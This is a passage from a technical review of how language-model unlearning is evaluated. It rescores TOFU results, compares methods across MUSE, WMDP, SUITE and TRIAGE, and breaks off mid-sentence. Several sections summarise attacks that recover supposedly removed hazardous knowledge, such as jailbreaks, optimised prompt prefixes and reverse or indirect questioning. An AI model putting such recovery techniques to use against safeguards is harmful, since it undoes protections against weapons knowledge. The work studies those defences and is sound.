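*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims in the literature. The goal of exact unlearning is a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set. Approximate unlearning is meant to remove the forget set's influence in a statistical sense. Heuristic unlearning is meant only to stop the model from producing the unwanted content, much as safety training does.

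Privacy tasks pursue exact or approximate unlearning. The usual formal standard, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, requires that

$$P(f_{\text{unlearn}}\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(f_{\text{retrain}}\in S)+\delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible models, and that the same inequality hold with the two models exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness in training, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a closer match. Because the condition runs in both directions, a model that knows less than the retrained reference can fail it just as one that knows more can. Methods that guarantee this typically need more than the gradients of the forget set, as *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* points out, and benchmarks test for resemblance instead. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), for instance, uses TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's PrivLeak.

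Over-unlearning is a fault under this definition because the fact that someone's record was in the training data may itself be secret. If a model assigns one patient's record a far lower probability than other records it wasn't trained on, an attacker can infer that somebody removed that record.

A developer who removes weapons knowledge has no such secret to keep. The target on WMDP is 25% accuracy, the score expected from guessing, and there is no retrained reference model to overshoot. Suppressing the knowledge further may even help, by leaving a margin against attempts to recover it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) better than RMU and its relatives. They suggest that this may be because the first three damage the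 model's ability to write. That damage is useful only if it is confined to the hazardous subject. Accuracy far below 25% would not be a further success, because a model must still be able to recognise the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

Copyright tasks add a requirement about wording: the model must not reproduce passages. It may still know what happens in a novel. Dorna and colleagues include two measures that suit this aim. Exact memorisation is the share of positions in a text at which the model's top prediction is the token that actually comes next. Extraction strength is

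$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text and $k$ is the length of the shortest opening from which the model completes the rest exactly. Neither measure penalises a model for finding the text too strange. MUSE, however, applies its privacy test to news and novels as well, so a method can stop all copying there and still fail for overshooting.

TOFU's truth ratio has versions for two of these aims. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer and $p'$ that of a wrong one. Dorna and colleagues measure knowledge as $p/(p+p')$ and contrast this with a privacy version, the smaller of $p/p'$ and $p'/p$, which is best at 1. A model that gives both answers equal probability scores 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second. Suppose further unlearning makes the wrong answer nine times as likely as the right one. The knowledge measure falls to 0.1, which counts as better forgetting,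 but the privacy measure falls to 0.11, which counts as a failure. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) says the truth ratio detects both under- and over-unlearning, but it does so only when the scoring penalises both.

### Rescoring the same models

The harmonic mean behind Dorna and colleagues' overall score for TOFU is three divided by the sum of the reciprocals of forgetting, privacy and utility. For gradient difference that gives

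$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.0033}+\frac{1}{0.79}}\approx 0.01$$

The privacy term contributes about 99% of the harmonic mean's denominator, so the other two scores barely affect the result. Without privacy, the harmonic mean of those two scores, 0.97 and 0.79, is 0.87. Dorna and colleagues publish this two-part score for all eight methods. Recomputing it from their component scores gives the same order, with differences of at most 0.01 due to rounding.

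| Method | With privacy (rank) | Without privacy (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |
| AltPO | 0.15 (4=) | 0.76 (2) |
| IdkDPO | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| NPO | 0.15 (4=) | 0.69 (4) |
| RMU | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| SimNPO | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| IdkNLL | 0.15 (4=) | 0.14 (8) |

Gradient difference goes from last to first, and SimNPO from first to sixth. Of the 28 pairs of methods, 19 switch order, and Kendall's tau between the two columns is −0.46. Both columns are based on the same checkpoints (saved copies of the unlearned models) and the same answers.

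The retrained reference model is the ideal in a privacy task, but it would be mediocre on a task that rewards forgetting without limit. When the privacy score is left out, its forgetting score of 0.31 and utility of 0.99 give a harmonic mean of 0.47, below six of the eight methods. The paper prints 0.58 for this model in both tables, which matches only the three-part score that includes privacy.

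The two-part formula has a similar effect on Cai and colleagues' scores on the same benchmark. Gradient difference again rises from last to first, with 0.87, while their own method, ROSU, drops from 0.58 to 0.52 and falls behind gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SimNPO. The type of average also affects the order. If Dorna and colleagues had taken the ordinary mean of all three scores, gradient difference would have come second with 0.59, despite a privacy score of almost zero.

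Copyrighted text offers a smaller example. In Fan, Wang and colleagues' experiments on MUSE-Books, NPO scores 2.1 on questions about the novels and RMU scores 24.4, so NPO wins if the aim is to remove as much as possible. RMU would win if the aim were to resemble a retrained model, since Lee and colleagues' retrained reference scored 28.9. RMU also retains slightly more knowledge (59.6 against 55.3). The order changes again if the forgetting has to survive quantization, a routine compression that stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, NPO's score on the novels rises to 30.3, while RMU's falls to 8.2 and its retained-knowledge score falls to 25.8.

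The TOFU rescoring is limited because Dorna and colleagues did not tune the methods for privacy. They tested each method's privacy with settings chosen for the two-part score. With gentler settings, gradient difference might have resembled the reference more closely, and tuning all the methods for privacy could produce a third ranking.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) suggests that the choice of settings affects the ranking. When it adds a measure of how thoroughly unlearning has erased knowledge from the model's internal layers to the privacy score, NPO and SimNPO swap second and third place. The new formula is not the only cause of the swap, because the settings chosen for both methods also shift towards higher learning rates or longer training.

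The privacy scores also rest on some of the less dependable measures. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures on 60 models, half of them trained on the forget-set facts in some form and half not. Three of the four membership attacks separated the two groups well, with AUCs of 0.92 or 0.93, and the fourth reached 0.81. However, the attacks' results on unlearned models were not very robust to compressing the weights to four bits or retraining the models on the forget set. On a rating that combines separation and robustness, extraction strength scored highest at 0.85, and the four attacks scored between 0.61 and 0.71. The survey also reports a view that membership inference is unsuitable for language models because it typically involves training many comparison models. That objection applies less to these four attacks, which need only one retrained reference model, but few developers could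 train even one.

Even when privacy is not scored, TOFU tests something different from a hazard task. Its forgetting score measures whether a model can reproduce or favour particular answers it recently learned in fine-tuning, and there is no chance level at which further suppression stops improving the score. WMDP requires a method to remove a whole field of knowledge, so gradient difference's 0.97 on TOFU is weak evidence of how well it would remove virology.

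### The form of the question

Even on one task with one aim, experimenters have to decide how to ask for the knowledge. WMDP's standard scoring takes the likeliest letter $\ell$ after a prompt $p$ that lists the options. An alternative shows only the question $q$ and compares the texts of the four answers:

$$\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}P(\ell\mid p)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_4\}}\frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a\mid q)$$

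Experimenters can also let the model write an answer and check it. The choice of scoring method can determine whether unlearning appears to have worked. Feng and colleagues attacked an unlearned model by putting an optimised string of text before each biology question. Accuracy was 53.9% when they compared answer letters and 26.3% when the model had to write its answer.

They then compared RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B, using the first 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects. They measured the success rate of a search for hidden knowledge, not ordinary accuracy. For each question, they looked for the shortest added text that made the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was shorter than a fixed limit. A high rate means the knowledge is still easy to bring out.

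RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate a little when the correct answer's letter only had to beat the other three, and a lot when it had to be the model's top prediction out of its whole vocabulary. When the model had to write out the correct answer, RMU lowered the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

This result is a useful warning about answer letters, but weak evidence about NPO in general. The samples are small, and the comparison does not match the two models on utility. In another experiment in the paper, the NPO model had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and the RMU model from full documents. If the same models were used here, NPO's failure on written answers may come from the format of its training material.

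Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested that possibility with 200 famous people as the unlearning targets. They applied gradient ascent and NPO to plain text about each person, and refusal training and DPO to question-answer pairs. They then asked for facts in four forms: a direct question, a blank to fill in, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model had to spell out character by character. The table gives the percentage fall in the probability of the right answer on the forget set, with the fall on the retain set in brackets. A minus sign marks a rise.

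| Base model and method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| Llama3, NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| Llama3, refusal training | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
| Llama3, DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 43 (16) | 41 (16) | 3 (1) | 55 (42) |
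| Mistral, NPO | 53 (27) | 55 (32) | 4 (1) | 80 (72) |
| Mistral, refusal training | 33 (13) | 24 (35) | 11 (12) | −3 (−7) |
| Mistral, DPO | 36 (16) | 38 (29) | 11 (11) | 51 (45) |

Refusal training makes Llama3 forget the most on direct questions, but gradient ascent and NPO make it forget far more on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues explain that refusal training and DPO teach the model to decline questions that resemble the training examples. Gradient ascent and NPO suppress the particular tokens in their training text, which do not include the letters that label the options, so they also become less effective on multiple choice.

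The explanation does not predict the order on Mistral. Gradient ascent and NPO cause the most forgetting there on direct questions, while refusal training and DPO cause the most on multiple choice, which is the opposite of Llama3. Tau between the two question forms is −0.67 on each base model. It is also −0.67 between the two base models' multiple-choice rankings, so changing the base model changes the order as much as changing the question form does.

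These reversals largely disappear once the score accounts for the retain set. On Llama3, refusal training lowers correct answers to direct questions by 58% for the facts it should remove and by 48% for the facts it should keep, so most of its apparent forgetting is a general tendency to refuse. Subtracting the fall on the retain set from the fall on the forget set gives a rough measure of selective forgetting: 40 points for NPO, 34 for gradient ascent, 16 for DPO and 10 for refusal training. With unrounded figures, this order holds for all four question forms on Llama3. On Mistral, NPO and gradient ascent rank above DPO and refusal training on every form, and only the order of NPO and gradient ascent changes. Some of these gaps are below two points, and the table reports no variation across seeds, but the form of the question seems to affect the ranking mainly when the score ignores losses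 on the retain set.

Ye and colleagues designed ROCR to work regardless of question format, but its effect still varies with format. It edits one layer so that the model treats the target person as somebody else. On Llama3, it lowers the probability of the right answer by 71% on direct questions but by 25% on multiple choice.

In a broader comparison, Fan, Wang and colleagues tested twelve methods on hazardous biology with Llama-3 8B. They grouped the methods into those that push the model's predictions away from the original (gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and two variants), those that disturb its internal activations (RMU and three relatives), and those that train it to refuse (DPO and two others). They measured forgetting by the model's accuracy at choosing the letter of the correct answer, and by the share of its written answers that a separate model classified as implying the correct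 one.

The gradient difference and NPO family generally produced the most forgetting on both multiple-choice and written answers. RMU and NPO could reach the same multiple-choice accuracy but differ widely on written answers. Refusal methods looked weakest on multiple choice, perhaps because a model that has learned to decline can still assign the highest probability to the right letter. Their results on written answers varied much more, and DPO did best among them.

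The tests behind NPO's good result on written answers and Feng and colleagues' apparently contradictory result measure different things. In Fan, Wang and colleagues' printed example, the NPO model answers a biology question by repeating a meaningless fragment, but an optimised addition to the prompt, as in Feng and colleagues' search, might still recover the right answer from such a model. The two studies also use different base models. The written test isn't fully open-ended either, because its prompt lists the four options and includes two examples of the expected format, so a model can get an answer right by copying an option.

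Counting utility as well as forgetting changes the order of the families. Fan, Wang and colleagues averaged forgetting over both question forms, and utility over multiple-choice exams and tasks that require writing, such as mathematics problems and following instructions. On both averages combined, the RMU family generally does best, followed by the refusal family and then the gradient difference and NPO family. They say that NPO and RMU have similar multiple-choice utility and that the damage from NPO shows only in written tasks. However, their MMLU scores of 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU suggest that this common multiple-choice exam would have revealed much of the damage.

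### How much of a reversal scoring can explain

Rescoring one set of TOFU models produces a tau of −0.46, so the same figure between two benchmarks that score differently is not, by itself, evidence that the type of knowledge affects the ranking. A reversal involving gradient difference or SimNPO is especially suspect if only one of the benchmarks includes privacy.

Differences in scoring can also hide a reversal. RMU beats NPO on both WMDP and TOFU's three-part score, so the two published overall rankings agree about this pair. But WMDP has no privacy component, so the fairer comparison is with TOFU's two-part score, which also leaves out privacy, and there NPO beats RMU.

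Other reversals occur even when the scoring stays the same. On KnowUnDo, which scores private facts and copyrighted books with the same two measures, adversarial samples and gradient ascent with a KL term swap ranks between the two halves. A different definition of success cannot explain that swap, so the cause must be the material, how the model learned it, or how well the settings suited each half.

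## Knowledge from pretraining and knowledge added by fine-tuning

TOFU and MUSE test the removal of knowledge a model has just gained from fine-tuning, while WMDP tests the removal of knowledge from pretraining. This difference might explain why NPO removes more than RMU on author profiles and less on weapons knowledge. A short fine-tuning run may leave a small, separate change in the weights that NPO can reverse, whereas a model's knowledge of virology may be stored in weights it also uses for the rest of biology.

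In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) sort existing benchmarks by whether the knowledge to be removed comes from pretraining, as in WMDP, or from fine-tuning, as in TOFU, MUSE and LUME. They object that a model fine-tuned for a test does not resemble a deployed one, where the unwanted knowledge is entangled with the rest of what the model has learned. *PULSE* (2025) criticizes TOFU and MUSE on similar grounds, and adds that pretrained knowledge may differ significantly from fine-tuned knowledge in how hard it is to remove.

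### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use one word for two problems. Let $D$ be the training data, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $S$ the forget set. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be every example in $D$ of the concept or behaviour that $S$ illustrates. The two goals are then

$$\text{untraining: }\ \mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\qquad\qquad\text{unlearning: }\ \mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

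Untraining aims to match the retrained reference model that TOFU and MUSE use. Unlearning, in this narrower sense, should produce a model like one never trained on the concept, even though the method uses only a sample of the data about it.

How far the goals diverge depends on how much the model owes to the particular examples. Triantafillou and colleagues use an existing measure of memorisation, which for an example $x$ with correct answer $y$ is

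$$\text{mem}(x)=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x)=y]-\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D\setminus\{x\})}[f(x)=y]$$

This is the drop in the chance of a right answer when $x$ is left out of training. If a thousand other pages explain the same point of cell biology, leaving one out changes almost nothing, so the correct way to untrain that page is to leave the model as it is. Unlearning the subject from the same page would require changing the model a great deal. Untraining and unlearning have the same goal when the forget set contains every example of the concept.

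Triantafillou and colleagues class the removal of personal data and of specified copyrighted passages as untraining, and the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning. The two problems need different tests. Membership inference attacks suit untraining, but a model could pass such a test and still retain knowledge of the whole hazardous subject from other documents. Methods may also fail to carry over. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when only some of the corrupted examples had been found. They leave open which existing methods suit which problem, so they give a reason to expect rankings to change but don't predict which methods will rank highest.

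The definition of unlearning is also hard to apply to WMDP. Nobody can list $S^{\text{full}}$ for a released model, and the papers in WMDP's forget set may not have been in its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe their definition as a sketch.

The distinction between untraining specific examples and unlearning a whole concept differs from the one between pretraining and fine-tuning. A newspaper could ask a developer to untrain one article from pretraining, and an experimenter could fine-tune a model on a large invented subject and then try to unlearn the subject from a sample of the data. The benchmarks happen not to include such cases. On TOFU, the two goals coincide if the concept is a fictitious author, because the forget set contains all 20 question-answer pairs about each author it covers.

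### Whole domains and single records

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, draw the line by the breadth of the request. Let $\phi$ be a function that assigns each text to a subject. A domain-level request names a subject $q_{\text{dom}}$, and an instance-level request names a particular statement $q_{\text{inst}}$, which gives two kinds of forget set:

$$\{x\in D:\phi(x)=q_{\text{dom}}\}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\{x\in D:x=q_{\text{inst}}\}$$

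They add to either set all texts that express the same information in other words, whether or not the model trained on them. Their *ideal* forget set for a single record therefore goes further than untraining, because the aim is to remove a fact in any phrasing. They treat WMDP and the Harry Potter novels as domains and TOFU as a set of instances.

The breadth of an unlearning request affects how much text a method needs. Xu and colleagues have the model write its own forget set before unlearning. To unlearn a domain, they ask the model for characters or concepts, have it generate text about each, and then use jailbreaks and a membership test to draw out what ordinary prompts miss. To unlearn a record, they ask only for rephrasings. On TOFU, the variety of the text often stops growing after one round.

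The Harry Potter novels are hard to place in any of these schemes. Xu and colleagues class them as a domain, while Triantafillou and colleagues use copyrighted sentences from them as an example of untraining. Another 2026 paper, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, places MUSE-Books between the two because its passages are specific but together describe one fictional world.

### How TRIAGE measures an update

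Danial Ataee and Peter Triantafillou (not the Triantafillou who proposed the term untraining) built TRIAGE to find out what kind of change each method makes inside a model. They tested twelve methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, its variant Adaptive-RMU, and the newer RSV, ATU, SPUL, Obliviate and LoKU+FILA. The base models were Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. They used Qwen3-32B only on WMDP and MUSE-Books.

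Their main measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, starts from the gradient of the model's loss on a text. If a small change to one weight would alter the loss a lot, the model's predictions on that text are sensitive to that weight. For a collection of texts $C$ and a weight $\theta_i$, the sensitivity is the average squared gradient, an estimate of a quantity known as Fisher information:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}$$

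Ataee and Triantafillou compute this for the weights in seven matrices of every layer, before unlearning ($\theta$) and after it ($\theta'$), and report the relative change:

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C)=\frac{\lVert\hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert\hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times100\%$$

They measure the shift on three kinds of text. For WMDP, the forget text is the biology and cybersecurity material to be removed, the adjacent text is general biology and programming, and the generic text is Wikipedia. For TOFU and MUSE, the adjacent text comes from the retain set. The adjacency gap is the shift on forget text minus the shift on adjacent text, so a positive gap means the update affected the forget text more than the adjacent text.

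To sort the updates, they also divide the generic shift by the larger of the other two, which gives a ratio $\rho$. They then apply four definitions in this order:

- **No-op:** every shift is below 1.5%.
- **Globally destructive:** $\rho$ is at least 0.75 and the generic shift exceeds 1%.
- **Partially localised:** the forget text shifts more than the adjacent text.
- **Collateral dominant:** the adjacent text shifts at least as much as the forget text.

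They chose the cut-off of 0.75 after looking at the results, but no WMDP run that changed the model measurably has a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any cut-off in that range gives the same classes. They also measured the curvature of the loss and perplexity, but did not use either in the classification.

### Four classes of update

On WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, RMU is the only method that shifts the forget text more than neighbouring text. The table also shows the relative drop in accuracy on WMDP's questions and on the adjacent subjects, which are MMLU's sections on virology, college biology and computer security.

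| Method | Shift: forget | Shift: adjacent | Shift: generic | Accuracy lost: forget | Accuracy lost: adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 11.62% | 2.20% | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |
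| Gradient difference | 2.81% | 4.69% | 11.40% | 55.1% | 59.0% |
| SPUL | 5.24% | 5.54% | 21.87% | 55.1% | 59.0% |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO are collateral dominant, and the last four methods in the table are globally destructive. ATU, Obliviate and RSV are no-ops, with shifts of at most 0.08% on forget and adjacent text.

The results on MUSE-Books are very different, although the base model is the same. NPO shifts the Harry Potter novels by 13.29% and the adjacent text by 0.03%. SimNPO and DPO behave similarly, shifting the novels by 13.16% and 13.38%. The same method can appear almost perfectly selective on these novels and still disturb text adjacent to hazardous biology twice as much as the biology itself.

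On TOFU and MUSE-News, most runs have almost no effect. Ataee and Triantafillou have 20 runs per model, including repeats of eight methods with random noise added. On TOFU, 15 of these are no-ops on Llama-3.1-8B, 19 on Llama-3.2-3B and 15 on Zephyr. On MUSE-News, 15 runs on each model are no-ops and the other 5 are globally destructive. For example, gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B shifts the news articles by 1.34% and Wikipedia by 22.87%.

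These results appear to be good evidence that the origin of knowledge matters, although several features of the experiment weaken that reading. On that reading, removing pretrained knowledge disturbs related knowledge, while removing fine-tuned knowledge either leaves related knowledge intact or requires hardly any change to the model.

### Sensitivity, damage and forgetting

A CoFi shift locates a change but does not show whether knowledge was removed. RMU's update is the most localised on WMDP, yet the model recovers 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forget questions after five epochs of retraining on 50 forget-set documents. The size of the shift is also a poor measure of damage. Gradient ascent multiplies perplexity on the WMDP forget text by about $10^{72}$, compared with $10^{4}$ for RMU, but gradient ascent produces the smaller CoFi shift on that text.

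The adjacency gap also does not track the matching gap in accuracy. Across the twelve methods, the correlation between the two is −0.13. NPO, for example, loses more accuracy on hazardous questions than on adjacent ones, although its internal shift is larger on adjacent ones. The correlation is weak partly because some methods did nothing or ruined the model, and neither gap means much in those cases. For the five methods that did neither, the table's figures give a correlation of 0.55, but with five points that could easily be chance. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend CoFi as a sign that a model needs further testing, and do not claim that it predicts damage to behaviour.

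The gap between RMU's two shifts on Llama-3.1-8B is also small. Their 95% intervals overlap (7.05 ± 0.32 and 6.04 ± 1.19), and the gap comes entirely from cybersecurity. On biology alone the shifts are 5.98% and 6.03%, which would make RMU collateral dominant. The intervals account for the choice of measurement texts but not for variation between unlearning runs. The direction of NPO's much larger gap is more certain than its size, since its biology shift is 7.5% in the main results and 12.3% in a robustness check on the same model.

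The noise-added runs are the closest the paper comes to repeated runs. On WMDP, all 32 pairs keep their class. But on MUSE-Books with Zephyr, Adaptive-RMU shifts the novels by 0.30% without the noise and 26.34% with it, so a single run can still give a misleading result.

### Base models and settings

Some methods also change class with the base model. On WMDP, RMU is a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localised on both Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr. The clearest evidence that RMU beats NPO at removing weapons knowledge comes from Zephyr, so a well-localised update does not explain that advantage. RMU is still more selective than NPO on Zephyr, with an adjacency gap of about −0.5 points against −9.5 for NPO. NPO, SimNPO and DPO are collateral dominant on all four models, and ATU and SPUL also keep the same class throughout.

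Ataee and Triantafillou also use one learning rate and one retain weight for each method, without tuning them separately for each benchmark. This matters most for TOFU and MUSE-News, where many runs are no-ops. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that undoing a brief fine-tuning may need little change, though they add that a no-op could equally be a failure. Failure seems more likely, because most of the no-op runs on TOFU leave perplexity within 10% of its starting value. Perplexity on text about the invented authors should be much higher for a model that had never seen them than for one just trained on that text for several epochs. NPO does remove TOFU's answers when Dorna and colleagues tune it.

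### The choice of adjacent text

The contrast between WMDP and MUSE-Books depends on what counts as adjacent. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute it to the origin of each benchmark's adjacent text, not to any change in the methods. In WMDP, general biology shares much of its content, and probably many of its weights, with hazardous biology. In MUSE-Books, one fine-tuning run added both the novels and the retained text to the model, and the researchers think this run altered only a narrow region of the weights.

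They check how close the texts are inside the model by taking the $k$ weights with the highest Fisher values for each kind of text and counting how many two kinds share:

$$M_k=\text{overlap}(\text{forget},\text{adjacent})-\text{overlap}(\text{forget},\text{generic})$$

A positive margin means that the forget text shares more of its most sensitive weights with the adjacent text than with Wikipedia. On WMDP, TOFU and MUSE-News, the margin is positive for both Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr at all three values of $k$, which range from 1,000 to 100,000. On MUSE-Books, it is negative at every $k$ on Zephyr and practically zero at one $k$ on Llama, even though the novels and their adjacent text are the most similar pair in a separate comparison of meaning. At $k=10{,}000$ on Llama, the adjacent text shares 75% of its most sensitive weights with Wikipedia and 54% with the novels.

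NPO's clean result on the novels may therefore mean only that the retained text was never at much risk. The measurement is also limited, because all 200 sampled passages come from the first of the four books in the forget set, so the novels column has no intervals.

TOFU provides a useful check, because its forget and retain sets also come from one fine-tuning. If that origin were enough to make an update selective, the methods that do register on TOFU should spare the other authors. They do not. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent shifts the authors to be removed by 11.64% and the others by 11.50%, and on Zephyr gradient difference gives 16.66% and 16.85%. Both sets consist of short profiles in the same style, unlike the novels and their encyclopedia. On this evidence, closeness between the texts matters more than when the model learned them. (Behavioural tests of overlap are a separate body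 of evidence.)

### Matched tests of origin

A better test would hold the type of knowledge fixed and vary only its origin. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*. They fine-tune multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on synthetic identities and fictitious landmarks. They then run NPO with identical settings on this new knowledge and on the models' pretrained knowledge of real faces and landmarks. On both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the fine-tuned knowledge drops sharply within the first epoch, while the pretrained knowledge declines much more slowly.

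This is the most direct evidence that the origin of knowledge affects how hard it is to unlearn. But origin may not explain the whole difference, because the pretrained items are real and the fine-tuned ones are invented, and a real landmark may have many more connections to other things the model knows. A difference in speed under one method also doesn't show whether origin changes how methods rank.

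Chew and colleagues support the experiment with a theoretical argument. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which a score for the target knowledge must fall from its level in the original model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge must lower the score for other knowledge by at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{K}\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{2K}-\varepsilon_0\right)$$

where $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants that come from the assumptions. For fine-tuned knowledge the cost can be zero, because one can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning.

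The bound is positive only when $\gamma>2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, so the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Reverting to the model from before fine-tuning also discards anything useful that the fine-tuning taught. On TOFU, it would remove knowledge of the 180 or more authors that the model must retain along with the 20 or fewer that it must forget.

Their ranking of nine methods for removing real-world pretrained knowledge, with settings tuned separately for each method, gives mixed support to the origin explanation. RMU ranks fifth on LLaVA and fourth on Qwen3-VL, above NPO, which is last on both models. This matches their order on WMDP. But gradient difference ranks first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL, and RMU should have ranked higher if its success on WMDP came from a special fit with pretrained knowledge. On LLaVA, RMU cuts accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images from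 75% to 5%, but on the text-only versions only from 80% to 74%.

Chew and colleagues also show that the ranking of methods can depend on the learning rate they share. On LLaVA, RMU clearly beats gradient ascent with a KL retain term when both use a rate of $10^{-5}$, but loses by a wide margin at $5\times10^{-5}$. TRIAGE uses the lower rate for gradient ascent and the higher one for RMU, so different rates could have changed its classes.

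Fine-tuned facts also vary in how easy they are to remove. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes models on identical facts and varies only the wording. Facts are easier to unlearn when the training text paraphrases each one several ways, and considerably harder when a fact to be forgotten shares a passage with facts to be kept. The second finding lends some support to the conjecture about KnowUnDo's private facts, since an author's address and awards come from the same short profile.

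### Narrow facts in pretrained models

The knowledge to be removed in WMDP comes from pretraining and is also very broad. Peleg and colleagues separate these two properties by removing narrow facts that models learned in pretraining. Their benchmark, SUITE, covers four topics, including the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, with 25 facts for each. They ask about every fact directly (how many seconds after lift-off did the shuttle break apart?), in reverse (which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds?), and through clues that never name the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if no phrasing gets the model to produce it.

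The table gives results for the *Challenger* topic on Llama-3.2-3B after training on SUITE's own data, which includes direct and reverse questions. The retained score is accuracy on facts the model should keep.

| Method | Still known, direct questions | Still known, any question | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 100% | 51.1% |
| RMU | 8% | 100% | 49.8% |
| NPO | 8% | 12% | 39.8% |
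| PDU | 12% | 36% | 46.8% |
| Gradient difference | 4% | 4% | 45.2% |

On direct questions, RMU appears to suppress the facts as well as NPO does, and it preserves more of the model's other knowledge. But adding the indirect clues recovers 68% of the facts from RMU's model, and adding the reverse questions recovers all of them, while NPO and gradient difference still suppress nearly every fact. Training on a wider range of questions helped NPO greatly but did not help RMU. When the training set contained only direct questions about the disaster, 96% of the facts were still recoverable after NPO, while all of them were recoverable after RMU with either training set.

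This result fits the origin explanation poorly. The knowledge comes from pretraining, as it does on WMDP, yet NPO forgets far more than RMU, as it does on TOFU. The comparison covers only one topic and one small model, and it does not match utility, since NPO loses ten points more of the retained knowledge. WMDP's multiple-choice scoring would also miss the leaks that SUITE finds. Even so, the result suggests that RMU's advantage on WMDP depends more on how broad the target is, or on how the questions test it, than on the knowledge coming from pretraining.

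The origin of the knowledge also cannot explain reversals between tasks where that origin is the same. WGA and SimNPO swap places between the Harry Potter novels and WMDP, and the experiments start from released models in both cases. SimNPO and NPO swap places between MUSE's news and novels, both of which the experimenters added by fine-tuning. Origin could still explain two of the better-supported reversals. RMU and NPO swap places between WMDP and TOFU, and CALIBURN and WGA do so between novels known from pretraining and TOFU's invented authors. In both reversals, however, the breadth of the target changes along with its origin.

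## Overlap between what is removed and what is kept

Rankings might also change because tasks differ in how closely the forget set resembles what the model must keep. TOFU's invented authors are easy to tell apart. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, searched TOFU's questions and answers for the full names of the authors to be forgotten. The search matched at least 99.7% of the forget set and no questions about the other authors. Nobody could write such a filter for hazardous biology. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of botulinum toxin, a possible weapon that is also used, as Botox, to treat migraine. It isn't clear whether a question about the treatment belongs in the forget set or the retain set.

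To explain a ranking reversal, overlap has to do more than make every method worse. Suppose method $A$ leads method $B$ on task 1, where overlap is low, and both score lower on task 2, where it is high. The order changes only if

$$[m_1(A)-m_2(A)]-[m_1(B)-m_2(B)]>m_1(A)-m_1(B)$$

In words, the extra amount that $A$ loses must be larger than its original lead.

### Entanglement and memorisation in image classifiers

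Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, ran the first systematic test, on networks that sort small photographs into classes. Let $\phi_i$ be the network's embedding of image $i$, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a class. Let $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ be the average embeddings of the retain set, the forget set and all the training images. Their entanglement score is

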